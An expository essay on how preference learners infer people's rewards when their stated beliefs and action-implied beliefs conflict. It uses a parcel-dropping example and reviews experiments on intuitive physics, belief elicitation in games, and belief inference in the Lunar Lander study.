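# Which belief a preference learner should trust when a person's statements and actions disagree

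## Why learning preferences requires knowing beliefs

A *preference learner* is any system that works out what people want from their choices, their statements or both. Its output is usually a *reward function*, a numerical description of how much a person wants each outcome. Economists have fitted such functions since the 1970s, largely to forecast how people would respond to untried policies. Machine learning researchers took up the problem around 2000, because many tasks are easier to demonstrate than to score. Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and call Google Maps the largest published application they know of. Its engineers used 110 million trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and the quality of recommended routes rose by 16 to 24%.

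A person's choice depends on what they want and what they expect to happen. Someone who packs an umbrella presumably wants to stay dry and thinks it may rain. An observer who sees only the umbrella has to assume something about what the person expects before inferring what they want. Most preference learners assume that people know how the world works, so they can infer the wrong preferences when people are mistaken. The problem is harder still when a person predicts one thing and acts as if another were true, because the learner then has two candidate beliefs that can imply opposite preferences.

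### Inverse planning

Planning means choosing actions based on goals and beliefs. *Inverse planning* infers a person's goals or rewards by finding the ones that would make their observed actions sensible, given their beliefs. Machine learning papers mostly call this inverse reinforcement learning. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares it to vision, where the brain works back from an image to the scene that produced it.

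The procedure applies Bayes' rule. The learner starts with a list of possible goals and a prior probability for each. For every goal, it computes the probability that a roughly sensible person with that goal would act as this person did. It then multiplies that probability by the goal's prior and rescales the results to sum to one.

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason this way. They showed 16 participants animated agents moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, paused the animation partway, and asked which goal the agent was heading for. The model's answers closely matched the participants'. In one comparison, the agent walked around a wall. When the wall was solid, participants thought goals A and B were about equally likely. When the wall had a gap, they judged B less likely, since an agent going to B would have gone through it. That inference is only good if the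 agent knows about the gap. The model's agent always knows, because the researchers set its beliefs to match the real maze and left inference about beliefs for later work.

To compute the likelihoods, a learner needs a rule connecting wants and beliefs to actions. The standard one makes the probability of an action proportional to exp Q(s, a):

P(a | s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, a′), summing over all available actions a′

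Here Q(s, a) is the value the person expects from taking action a in situation s. If two actions have equal Q, each has a probability of one half. A gap of 1 makes the better action about 73% likely, and a gap of 2.2 makes it 90% likely. So people mostly do what looks best to them, and serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Many versions multiply Q by a parameter that sets how consistent the person is. Rawat and Rust show that economists arrived at the same formula by assuming instead that people always pick the best option, but that each option also has some momentary appeal the observer cannot see.

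Q itself comes from two ingredients:

Q(s, a) = Σ b(s′ | s, a) × [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], summing over possible next situations s′

The reward function is r, V(s′) is the value of carrying on from s′, and γ discounts later rewards. The *dynamics belief*, b, is what the person thinks will follow from an action, whether or not they are right. The true dynamics determine what happens after the choice, but they do not appear in the formula because the person predicts outcomes using b. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) uses the rule in this form. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) takes a similar approach to beliefs about where things are. It computes the cost of each plan from the situation the agent believes it is in, then infers goals and beliefs together.

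### One action, many explanations

In a one-off choice, Q is each outcome's believed probability times its reward, summed over the outcomes. Someone deciding whether to enter a contest might think they have a 50% chance of a prize worth 10 to them, or a 25% chance of a prize worth 20. Q for entering is 5 either way, so the prediction about whether they enter is the same. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they estimated an expert's reward function and dynamics belief at the same time. They found that, without a further constraint, a truly high reward can't be distinguished from a falsely optimistic belief about the dynamics. They used a prior on how accurate the expert's model of the world is, which they say eases the problem only "to some extent".

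The ambiguity arises in ordinary behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a walker who takes a long way round to a vegetarian café. The walker may be avoiding a doughnut shop on the direct route, or may have hoped to eat at a nearby noodle shop that is closed today. The detour is good evidence of a taste for noodles if the walker thought the noodle shop was open, but no evidence about noodles if the walker knew it was closed.

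A preference learner has more unknowns to infer than behaviour provides numbers. For example, in a world with three situations and two actions, three numbers fully describe a person's behaviour, namely the probability of the first action in each situation. Rawat and Rust count 22 unknowns behind that behaviour, made up of the person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor.

Economists usually handle this by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the actual probabilities. This removes b from the unknowns, though the rewards are still not fully determined. The assumption is strong, and when it is false, the error ends up in the reward function. For example, a commuter who avoids a bridge because she wrongly thinks it is shut will appear to dislike bridges. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns in a review of travel models that the reward function can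 absorb beliefs and constraints the modeller left out.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example. A person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and has to choose between two short clips of it moving about a grid. In one, the robot moves to the left edge. The person picks that clip because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left would bring the robot back on the right, close to the treasure. A learner that knows the grid does not wrap, and assumes the person knows it too, concludes that there must be something very desirable at the left edge, which is actually a dead end.

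They also offer a partial solution. Their learner scores each clip by the reward within it plus the person's own estimate of the reward that will follow, and fits both quantities to the person's choices. They prove that the reward function recovered this way is faithful to the person's goals even when the person's beliefs are false. But the proof requires comparisons between clips, which are richer data than a record of someone going about their work. It also requires the person to judge every clip by the same belief about what will happen next, so it doesn't cover someone who judges different clips by different beliefs.

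### What behaviour alone cannot settle

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) give the most general result here, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever turns that reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases, and would also contain a false dynamics belief.

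Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the observed behaviour. So behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function, even if the learner has seen everything the person would ever do.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simpler explanations makes it harder to rule out such a silly planner, because the silly explanations are about as simple as explanations get. The person might want nothing and act by rote, want each act exactly as they perform it, or want the reverse and choose the worst option every time. Any sensible account of a person also has a mirror image of almost the same length, in which both the reward function and the planner change sign. A learner therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish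 a person who pursues what they want from one who hates it and plans backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible account is more complex than the silly ones, but they label this a conjecture and support it with qualitative argument.

Watching a person in more environments helps if they plan well and understand each one. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites results that two sufficiently different sets of dynamics are then enough to determine the reward. Without those assumptions, the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe can remain across any number of environments, because the planner may differ from good planning in all of them. They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what counts as reasonable wanting and planning that no amount of observation can supply.

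Nobody seriously thinks that people plan backwards, so a learner loses little by ruling it out. False beliefs are a more practical worry because they are common and can produce the same kind of reversal, with two explanations that are both believable.

### The parcel example

A worker rides a carriage along a straight track at 4 m/s, dropping parcels into bins below. A parcel takes 0.5 s to fall and keeps the carriage's forward speed, so it lands 4 × 0.5 = 2 m past the point where she let go. When only one bin is out, she releases the parcel about 2 m before the bin. But if asked where a dropped parcel goes, she says it falls straight down.

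Her answer is a common one. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* (Vicovaro, 2023) reviews experiments in which about half of participants predicted that a ball released from a moving carrier would drop vertically. It is also plausible that her actions would be more accurate than her answer, since people's physical skill does not always match their reasoning about physics, as *Different Physical Intuitions Between Tasks, Not Domains* discusses.

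Now there are two bins, 2 m apart. She releases a parcel directly over the near one, and it lands in the far one. Which bin did she want?

If she was acting on a straight-down belief, she wanted the near bin and missed. If she was acting on a carry-forward belief, she wanted the far bin and hit it. Assume that she releases at this point with probability 0.9 if her goal and belief call for it and 0.1 if they do not. (With one alternative release point, that is the gap of 2.2 in Q mentioned above.)

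| Probability of a release over the near bin | She wants the near bin | She wants the far bin |
|---|---|---|
| She acts on a straight-down belief | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| She acts on a carry-forward belief | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The *decision belief* is the belief that in fact produced the choice being interpreted. Let q be the probability that it was carry-forward, and suppose that it has no bearing on which bin she wants. Averaging over the two beliefs gives:

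P(release | far bin) = 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

P(release | near bin) = 0.1q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.8q

These add up to 1. If the bins were equally likely beforehand, the priors cancel in Bayes' rule and leave

P(far bin) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The answer ranges from 0.10 to 0.90 depending only on the belief. At q = 0.5 the answer is 0.50, the same as the learner's starting value, so the learner learns nothing from the release.

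Repeating the action does not fix this. Suppose she makes the same release ten times, with the same conditions, desired bin and belief each time, and with independent slips. Slips can no longer explain the pattern, so the probability of the far bin settles almost exactly at q. The range of possible answers widens from 0.10–0.90 to practically 0–1. Cleaner data on her actions therefore makes the learner depend more on what it assumed about her belief. Changing the carriage's speed would help, because she would shift her release point only if she held the carry-forward belief. But that works only because the learner has already ruled out every belief except carry-forward and straight-down, which is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann had in mind.

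### Two readouts and four models

So the learner needs a value for q, but nobody can observe a decision belief directly. The learner can instead use a *belief readout*, a way of measuring a dynamics belief either by asking or by inferring it from actions. Asking yields the *stated belief*, the one a person reports when someone has them predict, draw or explain what will happen. Actions yield the *action-implied belief*, the dynamics belief under which a person's actions make most sense, given known goals. This inference depends on knowing the goals. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that could recover what servers believe about where to aim because the reward was not in doubt, since servers want to win the game. The goal is likewise known in the worker's single-bin drops.

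Both readouts are evidence about the decision belief, and for the worker they disagree. There are four ways to model that:

- The learner can infer the decision belief from actions with known goals and carry it over to the new choice, as Reddy and colleagues' algorithm does, which here puts q near 1.
- It can take the stated belief at face value, which puts q near 0.
- It can assume that she has one belief and treat her statement as a noisy reading of it, weighted by its *report reliability*, the probability that a statement correctly expresses the belief the learner uses it to measure.
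- It can assume that she has two beliefs, one behind her answers and one behind her releases, and model what decides which of them acts.

All four are attempts to find out what she wanted when she dropped the parcel. Helping her with the next parcel also involves her *reflective belief*, the belief she would hold after seeing the relevant evidence and the conflict in her own responses. If she watched a slow-motion film of her own drops, she might well stop believing that the parcel falls straight down.

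## Checking that words and actions really disagree

The four models matter only if the worker's two beliefs really differ. So far the evidence is her answer to a general question, which she may have given while on solid ground, and a series of drops from a moving carriage. Some of the gap could come from how the evidence was collected, so a learner should run a few checks before choosing a model.

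The learner should first put both readouts on one scale, because "straight down" is a phrase and a release point is a distance. It can ask the worker to mark on the floor where a parcel will land if she lets go at a given point. If she marks the spot directly below, she has stated a forward carry of 0 m. In her single-bin drops, where the goal is known, she lets go 2 m early, which implies that she expects a carry of 2 m.

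The two readouts should also come from situations with the same speed, height and parcel, and the worker should have the same information in both. If she is asked "where does a dropped parcel go?", she may picture a stationary carriage, for which her answer is correct. Asking her while she rides along at 4 m/s avoids this ambiguity.

An apparent disagreement can also come from error. At 4 m/s, letting go 0.1 s late moves the landing point by 0.4 m, so a single drop that implies a carry of 1.6 m is compatible with a belief in 2 m. But if she believed that things fall straight down, she would have to let go half a second early every time to produce her usual releases, which is too large and too regular an error to be a slip. Her answer also contains error, especially if she has never thought about the question and would answer differently tomorrow.

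Finally, asking may change what she does. A worker who has just said that parcels fall straight down might start releasing them directly over the bin. The learner can guard against this by recording some drops before anyone asks, or by asking only half of the workers and comparing the two groups.

### The pendulum study

The experiment in Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018), *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, is a good model for most of these checks. Students watched a ball swinging from a cord on a computer screen. In the catching task, the program cut the cord at a marked point and the student moved a bucket to where the ball would land. In the releasing task, the bucket stayed in place and the student chose when to cut the cord. Afterwards, each student was given four pictures of the pendulum and drew the path the ball would take if the cord were cut at the moment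 shown. The same physics gives the right answer in all three tasks.

The researchers also matched the trials by using the landing point in each catching trial as the bucket's position in a releasing trial. In each task, students did 48 different trials five times each. The researchers hid the ball's fall except in one practice trial per task, and students found out only whether it had gone in, so they had little chance to learn the path by watching. Smith and colleagues analysed data from 32 of the 35 students, leaving out three who often seemed to be responding at random.

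The researchers converted each drawing into bucket positions so they could compare it with the student's catches. Raters marked points along each drawn line, and the researchers fitted a straight line or a curve through the points and extended it downwards. A student who trusted their own drawing would have put the bucket where the fitted line or curve crossed the bucket's height. Four drawings and three bucket heights gave 12 bucket positions per student, each with a matching catching trial.

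Allowing for error was harder, because people who understand the physics accurately can still miss in systematic ways. When catching, students tended to put the bucket too close to the middle of the screen. When releasing, they often overshot the bucket. A learner that assumed these misses came only from beliefs would conclude that each student held two different false beliefs, one per task. Smith and colleagues instead modelled a person who uses Newton's equations but has imprecise perception and timing. This person is unsure how far away the pendulum is, which affects how strong gravity should look on the screen. They also become less certain of the ball's path the further it falls, and don't cut the cord at exactly the moment they intend. The tasks involve different noise, so the same physical beliefs produce different misses in each.

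The model's predictions correlated with the students' average responses at r = 0.988 for catching and r = 0.998 for releasing, where 1 would be a perfect match. These correlations are high partly because averaging over 32 people removes most of the individual scatter. The model also predicted the students' errors, which is more impressive. Their average deviations from the true answer correlated with the model's at 0.92 for catching and 0.93 for releasing. Smith and colleagues also tried four rules based on the mistakes people make in drawings, including one in which the ball always drops straight down, but all four fitted the catches and releases much worse.

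The bucket positions from the drawings correlated with the Newtonian model at 0.946, but even a crude drawing can get the ball to land on roughly the correct side. The drawings' errors ran opposite to the model's, with a correlation of −0.41. A learner that used only the overall correlation, without checking the errors separately, would have missed this conflict.

Averages can also hide a mixture of people who are good and bad at physics. Smith and colleagues therefore fitted each student separately and found that the Newtonian model fitted best for 24 of the 32. Only 7 of the 32 drew roughly correct paths, including 5 of those 24. The other 19 of the 24 caught and released as if they understood the ball's motion, but drew it wrongly or in a way the raters couldn't classify. For the remaining eight students, one of the drawing-based rules fitted the catches and releases best, but none of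 these students drew the kind of path that their best-fitting rule would produce.

The most useful comparison for a preference learner is between the same person's drawings and catches. On average, a student's catches correlated at only 0.17 with the bucket positions from their drawings. To test whether catches were simply too erratic to predict, the researchers took the five catches each student had made in the same situation, held one out, and predicted it from the average of the other four. This correlation was 0.52, so people's other catches predicted their catches a good deal better than their drawings did. The drawings have no such baseline because each student drew each path only once, and very noisy drawings could also produce a correlation as low as 0.17.

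The students always drew last, after 480 trials of catching and releasing, so any who were tired or bored may have drawn carelessly. But because drawing came last, it can't have changed how anyone caught or released.

### Whether seeing motion removes the gap

Students might have drawn better paths if they had seen the pendulum swing, but this had not yet been checked. They had watched it move before catching and releasing, but drew on a picture of a stationary one.

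In a second experiment, Smith and colleagues asked 67 new students to draw the path on a screen with a mouse. They randomly chose 33 to watch the pendulum swing until the cut, while the other 34 saw only the final image. If the still picture had caused the bad drawings, the students who saw motion should have drawn the correct path more often.

Seeing the ball move changed students' drawings at two of the four cutting points. At the bottom of the swing, where the ball moves fastest, students who saw only a still image were more likely to draw it falling straight down, while those who had watched it move tended to realise that it would keep going sideways. At the top of the swing, where the ball is momentarily still and does drop straight down, only 6% of those who had watched it move drew the correct path, compared with 24% of those who saw the still image. At the other three points, including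 the bottom, the researchers found no difference in how often the two groups were right.

They conclude that motion gave people information about the ball's speed but did not lead them to use better physics. That seems fair, though groups of this size could be too small to reveal a modest improvement. The experiment also compared groups of people who only drew, so it can't show whether motion would bring a given person's drawings closer to their catches.

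The result at the bottom of the swing shows that some people give straight-down answers because they haven't taken in that the object is already moving. The same may be true of the worker. If she still marks the spot directly below when she is riding the carriage, that explanation is much less likely.

### What a real gap can mean

A gap that survives these checks still has two possible explanations, and the pendulum data do not settle which is right.

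People may draw a falling ball's path using the same mental process they use to catch a ball, but with more noise. To draw the path, a person has to estimate many positions in an imagined fall, and the instruction "draw the path" seems to demand less precision than getting a ball into a bucket. Someone who sketches a curve from a few rough points can easily end up with a straight line.

Alternatively, people may use different processes for the two tasks, catching the ball by running a mental simulation but drawing its path by reasoning from rules they can put into words, such as that the ball is moving right and gravity will pull it down. Smith and colleagues think this is more likely. In earlier studies, people who described the motion in words made the same mistakes even when they had not drawn anything first, which is hard to explain as sloppy drawing. Smith and colleagues suggest an experiment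 that varies how precise the drawing has to be, but requiring more precision might well improve the drawings whichever explanation is right.

A preference learner needs to know whether a person's words and actions disagree because of noise in measuring a single belief or because different processes produce them, in which case the person may hold two beliefs.

### Words and actions in games

Economists have run similar checks on beliefs about other people. In a simple two-person game, each player picks an action without seeing the other's choice, and the two actions together determine how much each player earns. A player's *best response* is the action that earns the most on average, given what they expect the other player to do.

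Payoffs let us compare a player's stated belief with the belief her action implies. Suppose action A pays 10 if the opponent goes left and nothing otherwise, while action B always pays 4. A player who says there is a 70% chance of left should expect 7 from A and 4 from B. If she picks B anyway, her action implies that she puts the chance of left below 40%. This assumes that she cares only about her average earnings. A cautious player might prefer the certain 4 even if she believes the chance of left is 70%, and her choice would then reflect her dislike of risk without contradicting her stated belief.

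In *Stated beliefs and play in normal-form games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) had people play 14 games with three actions for each player, and state how likely they thought each of the opponent's actions was. The players got no results until the end, so they could not learn from one game to the next. On average, they failed to choose the best action given their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. Someone choosing at random would fail about two thirds of the time.

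A failure rate like that doesn't necessarily mean that people have two beliefs. When two actions are worth nearly the same, a small slip can produce a mismatch. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker therefore treated both actions and statements as noisy responses to the money at stake. They estimated the average belief behind each and tested whether the two could be equal. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, a survey of such experiments, report that the test rejected equality in most of the games. The statements also showed deeper strategic thinking than the actions. In the working-paper version, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2004) say that players appeared to pay more attention to the opponent's incentives when stating beliefs than when playing.

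Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, list best-response rates from seven studies. The lowest is Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's 52%. The highest is 89%, for a game with only two actions, where guessing would give 50%. Rey-Biel (2009), in *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games*, found a rate of 67.2% in ten games with three actions each. Lack of thought doesn't seem to be the main reason for the mismatches. Alempaki, Colman and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating the failure to best respond in experimental games*, led players through a structured deliberation before they chose, and still only just over half of the choices fitted the players' stated values and beliefs.

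Uncertainty is a better candidate. Wolff and Folli suggest that people form a new probability estimate each time they need one, rather than keeping a single one in mind, which would explain why many give a different answer when asked again. Suppose there are two options, and one time in five a person's estimate falls on the wrong side of the threshold where the better option changes. If the action and the statement use independent estimates, they will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. About a third of that person's choices would then conflict with their words, even though they have only one underlying belief.

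Wolff and Folli came to this idea after a puzzling experiment. They showed players up to 360 choices that earlier participants had made in the same game, but seeing more choices did not make players more consistent overall. The idea could explain this result, since new information can make people less certain as well as more certain. When the information appeared to contradict what a player already thought, more of it made the player's statements and actions less consistent. Otherwise, more of it tended to make them more consistent. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for how much players stood to lose from each mistake. In a later experiment, players' actions also matched their stated beliefs more often when they said they were more certain of those beliefs.

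Uncertainty of this kind can explain many mismatches, but it doesn't fully explain what Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker found. If people drew both estimates from the same pool, their statements and actions would often disagree, but there is no obvious reason for the statements to be more strategic than the actions.

### Whether asking changes the behaviour

Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker also checked whether asking players about their beliefs changes how they play. Some players finished all the games before learning that they would be asked, and others stated their beliefs first. The effects on actions were mostly insignificant. Still, Wolff and Folli list best-response rates of 59% for the players who stated beliefs first and 52% for the others, so asking first may have brought actions slightly closer to stated beliefs.

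Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, found a clearer effect. Their players stayed in fixed pairs for 36 rounds of a game. One player in each pair could win $3.80 by choosing "up" when the partner chose "left", and never more than $0.20 otherwise. The partner could never win more than $0.20. In one version, players weren't asked about their beliefs. In another, they guessed their partner's next move for no reward. In the third, they gave a probability for that move before each round and earned money for accuracy.

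The paid question changed how the players with the big prize behaved in the first 12 rounds, but made no significant difference by the last 12. The unpaid guess had no detectable effect on them, and neither question detectably affected their partners. Rutström and Wilcox then estimated the beliefs that would best explain the early choices. Players who weren't asked either question started out as if there were an 89% chance that their partner would go left. For players asked the paid question, the figure was 45%. In the first round, 40% of partners in the first group and 35% in the second actually went left. The 89% is a rough estimate, but being paid to think about the partner seems to have made players act on a more realistic belief.

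The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker used many games played once, while Rutström and Wilcox used one repeated game, which they had picked with computer simulations to make a change in behaviour easy to detect. Rutström and Wilcox also conjecture that asking people about their beliefs affects their behaviour when they feel an automatic pull towards one option, such as a big prize, and careful thought points the other way. If so, asking could remove the conflict a preference learner is meant to measure, because these are also the cases in which words and actions are most likely to disagree.

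Schotter and Trevino are less worried about this because they think asking mostly speeds up learning that would have happened anyway. But their survey also covers three experiments in which people decided how much to pay into a common fund. Asking about beliefs lowered contributions in one, raised them in another and made no difference in the third. A learner therefore can't assume that a question will push people in a particular direction, so it is safer to observe their actions first.

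Rutström and Wilcox also tested which kind of belief predicts actions better. Their "inferred" beliefs come from a formula that updates a player's expectation from the partner's past moves, with parameters fitted to the player's own choices. These are close to action-implied beliefs but not identical, because the formula also uses the partner's moves. The inferred beliefs predicted actions better, with an average correlation with choosing "up" of 0.29, against 0.21 for the beliefs players stated. The advantage is small and was significant on some tests but not others. The inferred beliefs also benefited somewhat from extra parameters fitted to the same choices they were used to predict.

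Nyarko and Schotter had reached the opposite conclusion in an earlier experiment. According to Schotter and Trevino, players in that experiment best responded to their stated beliefs almost twice as often as to any belief computed from past moves. So neither kind of belief predicts better in every game, and a learner that has found a real conflict can't resolve it by always trusting the same kind.

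### False alarms

Several things can look like a conflict between two beliefs and turn out to be something else:

- The wording exaggerates the gap. It shrinks once both readouts are in the same units, as when the worker says "straight down" but marks a spot 1.5 m ahead.
- The question leaves out something the person can see when acting. Her answer changes when she gives it from the moving carriage.
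- The person is unsure. Her answers vary from one asking to the next, and the mismatches cluster where she has little confidence or the options are nearly equal.
- Her timing is off. A steady delay shifts every release in the same direction, but it disappears if someone else drops the parcel and she only has to place the bin.
- The question changed the action. People who have just answered it behave differently from people whom nobody has asked.
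- The person is hedging. Someone who earns money for both a choice and a prediction can bet on different outcomes to be sure of winning one of them. The mismatch becomes rarer when only one of the two pays. In one game that Schotter and Trevino describe, players hedged 32.5% of the time when both paid and about 15% when only one did.

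## Using the belief that produced the choice

Suppose the worker passes every check, so her words and actions really do disagree. To infer from her release which bin she wanted, a learner needs to know the expectation she acted on. If she let go expecting the parcel to travel 2 m, she was aiming at the bin 2 m ahead, even if she sincerely believes that parcels fall straight down. Similarly, a fast typist may be wrong when asked where the letters are on the keyboard, but nobody would use her answer to work out which word she meant to type.

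The expectation doesn't have to be true, either. If someone misreads a lift panel and presses 4 expecting to reach the fifth floor, they want the fifth floor. The facts about the lift and the person's description of it matter only as evidence of what they expected when they pressed the button.

This argument follows directly from the formula for Q, where b is the belief the person used. Mistakes about b also matter in practice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a proof that a learner with a wrong model of how people behave almost always infers a wrong reward function. The decision belief is hard to find, but the learner can look for it in the person's other choices, especially those where it already knows what the person wanted.

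### Five drops with a known goal

The worker has made five earlier drops with only one bin out, so her goal was clear each time. She let go about 2 m before the bin in four of them, which fits the carry-forward belief, and directly over it in the other, which fits the straight-down belief.

As before, she makes a given release with probability 0.9 if her goal and belief call for it and 0.1 if they do not. Each early release is therefore 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely if she acts on the carry-forward belief, and the release over the bin is 9 times as likely if she acts on the straight-down belief. If the learner starts with even odds between the two beliefs, the odds for carry-forward become

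9 × 9 × 9 × 9 ÷ 9 = 729 to 1

This makes q = 729/730, or 0.999. In the puzzling drop, two bins were out and she let go over the near one. The formula P(far bin) = 0.1 + 0.8q gives 0.90, so the learner is 90% sure that she wanted the far bin. Had it trusted her statement completely, it would have been 90% sure that she wanted the near bin.

More drops of this kind would hardly change the answer. The learner is already almost certain what she believes, and the remaining 10% is the chance that she slipped on the two-bin drop.

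The calculation assumes that one belief produced all six drops. It treats the odd release as a slip, although that time she may have been acting on her stated belief. It also includes only two beliefs and one decision per drop. Most tasks involve many possible beliefs and long sequences of actions, so they need a more general method.

### Fitting a belief to actions

Reddy and colleagues developed a method for inferring what a person thought would happen, using only the situations they faced and the actions they took. Standard methods for learning how a system works need examples of a situation, an action and what happened next. They don't help here because the recorded outcomes come from the real world and don't show what the person expected.

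The method starts with several training tasks whose reward functions the learner knows, such as reaching different targets on a map. Each task i has its own reward function R_i and its own action values Q_i, because the same move can be good for one target and bad for another. But all the tasks share one dynamics belief, b. The formula for Q introduced earlier connects them, with R_i as the reward function. The method also specifies V_i, the value of carrying on from a situation:

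V_i(s) = log Σ exp Q_i(s, a), summing over available actions a

If the two available actions are worth 5 and 0, V is 5.007, about the value of the better one. If both are worth 5, V is 5.69, because the formula adds a bonus for having several good options. Together, the two formulas make up the *soft Bellman equation*, where "soft" means V is a smoothed version of the best action's value.

Any candidate belief now implies a value for every action, and those values imply how likely the person is to take each one. The learner can therefore score a belief by how probable it makes the person's actual choices, as it did with the worker's five drops.

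Ideally, the learner would find the belief and action values that make the observed actions most probable while satisfying the soft Bellman equation exactly, for every action in every situation. Reddy and colleagues instead allow small violations and penalise them. They define the error δ_i(s, a) as the gap between Q_i(s, a) and the value that the formula for Q gives under the belief b, and minimise

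−Σ log P(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ_i(s, a)²

The left-hand sum runs over the observed actions and shrinks as they become more probable. The right-hand sum runs over all situations and actions, and shrinks as the action values get closer to those the belief implies. The constant ρ sets the weight on the right-hand sum. If ρ were zero, the learner could pick any action values that fitted the behaviour, and it would learn nothing about b. When there are infinitely many situations, as in a game with continuous movement, the method checks the errors at a random sample of situations.

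### Ruling out silly beliefs

Several beliefs can fit the same actions equally well. If the learner has only seen a person head for one target, it may infer that the person believes whatever they press takes them straight there. Reddy and colleagues suggest two remedies.

One way to identify the belief behind a person's choices is to observe them in several tasks with different goals. A belief that every button leads to the red square can't explain what someone does when they want the blue square. Since the same belief applies in every task, each new goal rules out more of the possible beliefs.

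The other is a prior that keeps the belief close to reality. The learner assumes that when a person presses a button, they expect an effect that one of the available buttons really has. They may have confused "left" with "down", but they don't expect "left" to teleport them across the map.

This prior would be a poor choice for the worker. When she lets go, the parcel is bound to land 2 m ahead. If she waited, it would land further on, but nothing she can do from that point will put it directly below her. The prior would therefore rule out the straight-down belief before the learner had observed any drops. Many false beliefs are about outcomes that no available action can produce, so a prior based on real outcomes can remove the belief the learner is trying to infer.

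Once the learner has fitted the person's belief about the dynamics, it can infer their reward in tasks where the reward is unknown, by running ordinary inverse planning with the fitted belief in place of the true dynamics. It can also help someone without learning their reward function, by inferring what they expected their action to do and then taking the action that actually has that effect.

### Simulated users

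Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users, whose beliefs they could set. In one test, users moved around a 7 × 7 grid with scrambled controls, so that a user who pressed "left" might move down. The method recovered what the users thought the buttons did, and its accuracy improved with more training tasks. The problem was much easier when the controls were scrambled the same way everywhere than when the scrambling varied across the grid. The prior also helped most reliably in the easier case.

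Another simulated user had a mistaken view of physics much like the worker's stated one. It had to steer a dot to a target with arrow keys that changed the dot's acceleration, but it believed that the keys set the dot's velocity and that there was no inertia, so the dot kept overshooting the target and swinging back, or left the screen. The method correctly inferred these beliefs from the user's key presses.

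The test closest to the worker's problem asked whether a learner could recover an unknown reward from misguided behaviour. A standard learner failed when it assumed that the scrambled-button user understood the controls, but it recovered accurate rewards when it used the fitted belief. The researchers also tried estimating rewards and beliefs at the same time, without any tasks where the reward was known. This did better than chance but much worse than their own method, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result would suggest.

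The simulated users in these tests were programmed to choose as the method assumes, so the tests show that the calculations work under that assumption, but not whether real people choose that way.

### The Lunar Lander study

Reddy and colleagues recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, so there were nine tasks, each with a known goal. After a short practice, each person played 45 rounds with assistance and 45 without, and the researchers varied which came first.

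The game has seven physics settings, including engine power and game speed. The researchers drew 100 random combinations and looked for those that would have made people's unassisted play closest to optimal. Game speed mattered far more than any other setting. People played as though the game ran more slowly than it does, which would make the forces weaker and the motion gentler. The assistance used this belief to work out where each key press would have taken the lander in the slower game, then chose the action that came closest to that result in the real one.

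With assistance, people had significantly more successful landings and significantly fewer crashes. They also rated their agreement with statements about the game from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25, and agreement that they intuitively understood the game's physics rose from 4.58 to 6.00. Agreement that "my actions were carried out" rose only from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. The larger rise for intended actions makes sense if the assistance replaced people's literal key presses with something closer to what they meant.

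The fitted belief was clearly useful, but it's less clear that the players held it. Nobody knows what a player believes about the game, so there was nothing to check the fit against. Reddy and colleagues take the success of the assistance as a sign that the fit was accurate. But the assistance also cut the lander's average speed by 30%, and a slower lander might be easier to fly whatever the player believes. The study compared this assistance only with no assistance, so it can't separate the two explanations. The researchers also tested whether the method can recover an unknown reward only in simulation, not with human behaviour.

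### What else the fitted belief can contain

The method assumes that people choose nearly optimally given their beliefs, so it treats almost any systematic error in their play as the result of a false belief. For example, a player who knows exactly how fast the lander is falling but reacts too slowly will play as if they believed the game were slower. In the study, each participant's own play led to the same fitted model as the pooled play of earlier participants. Either a shared misconception or a shared limit on reaction time would produce this result.

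Reddy and colleagues partly grant the point, noting that people who understand a system perfectly may still plan with a simplified version of it because the full version is too much to compute. If someone planned with a simplified model, the learner still needs that model to work out what they were trying to do, whether or not they would endorse it as a belief.

A reaction delay can produce the same action as a false belief in one situation and a different action in another. Suppose the worker knows that a parcel takes 0.5 s to fall but always lets go 0.1 s later than she means to. At 4 m/s, she releases parcels 1.6 m before the bin. She would release them at the same point if her timing were perfect but she believed that parcels fall in 80% of the time they really take. If the carriage is raised to four times the height, a fall takes 1 s. At the same speed, the worker with the delay will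 let go 3.6 m before the bin, while the one with the false belief will let go 3.2 m before it. A learner that observed only the original height couldn't tell the two apart, and would make wrong predictions at the new height if it assumed the wrong one.
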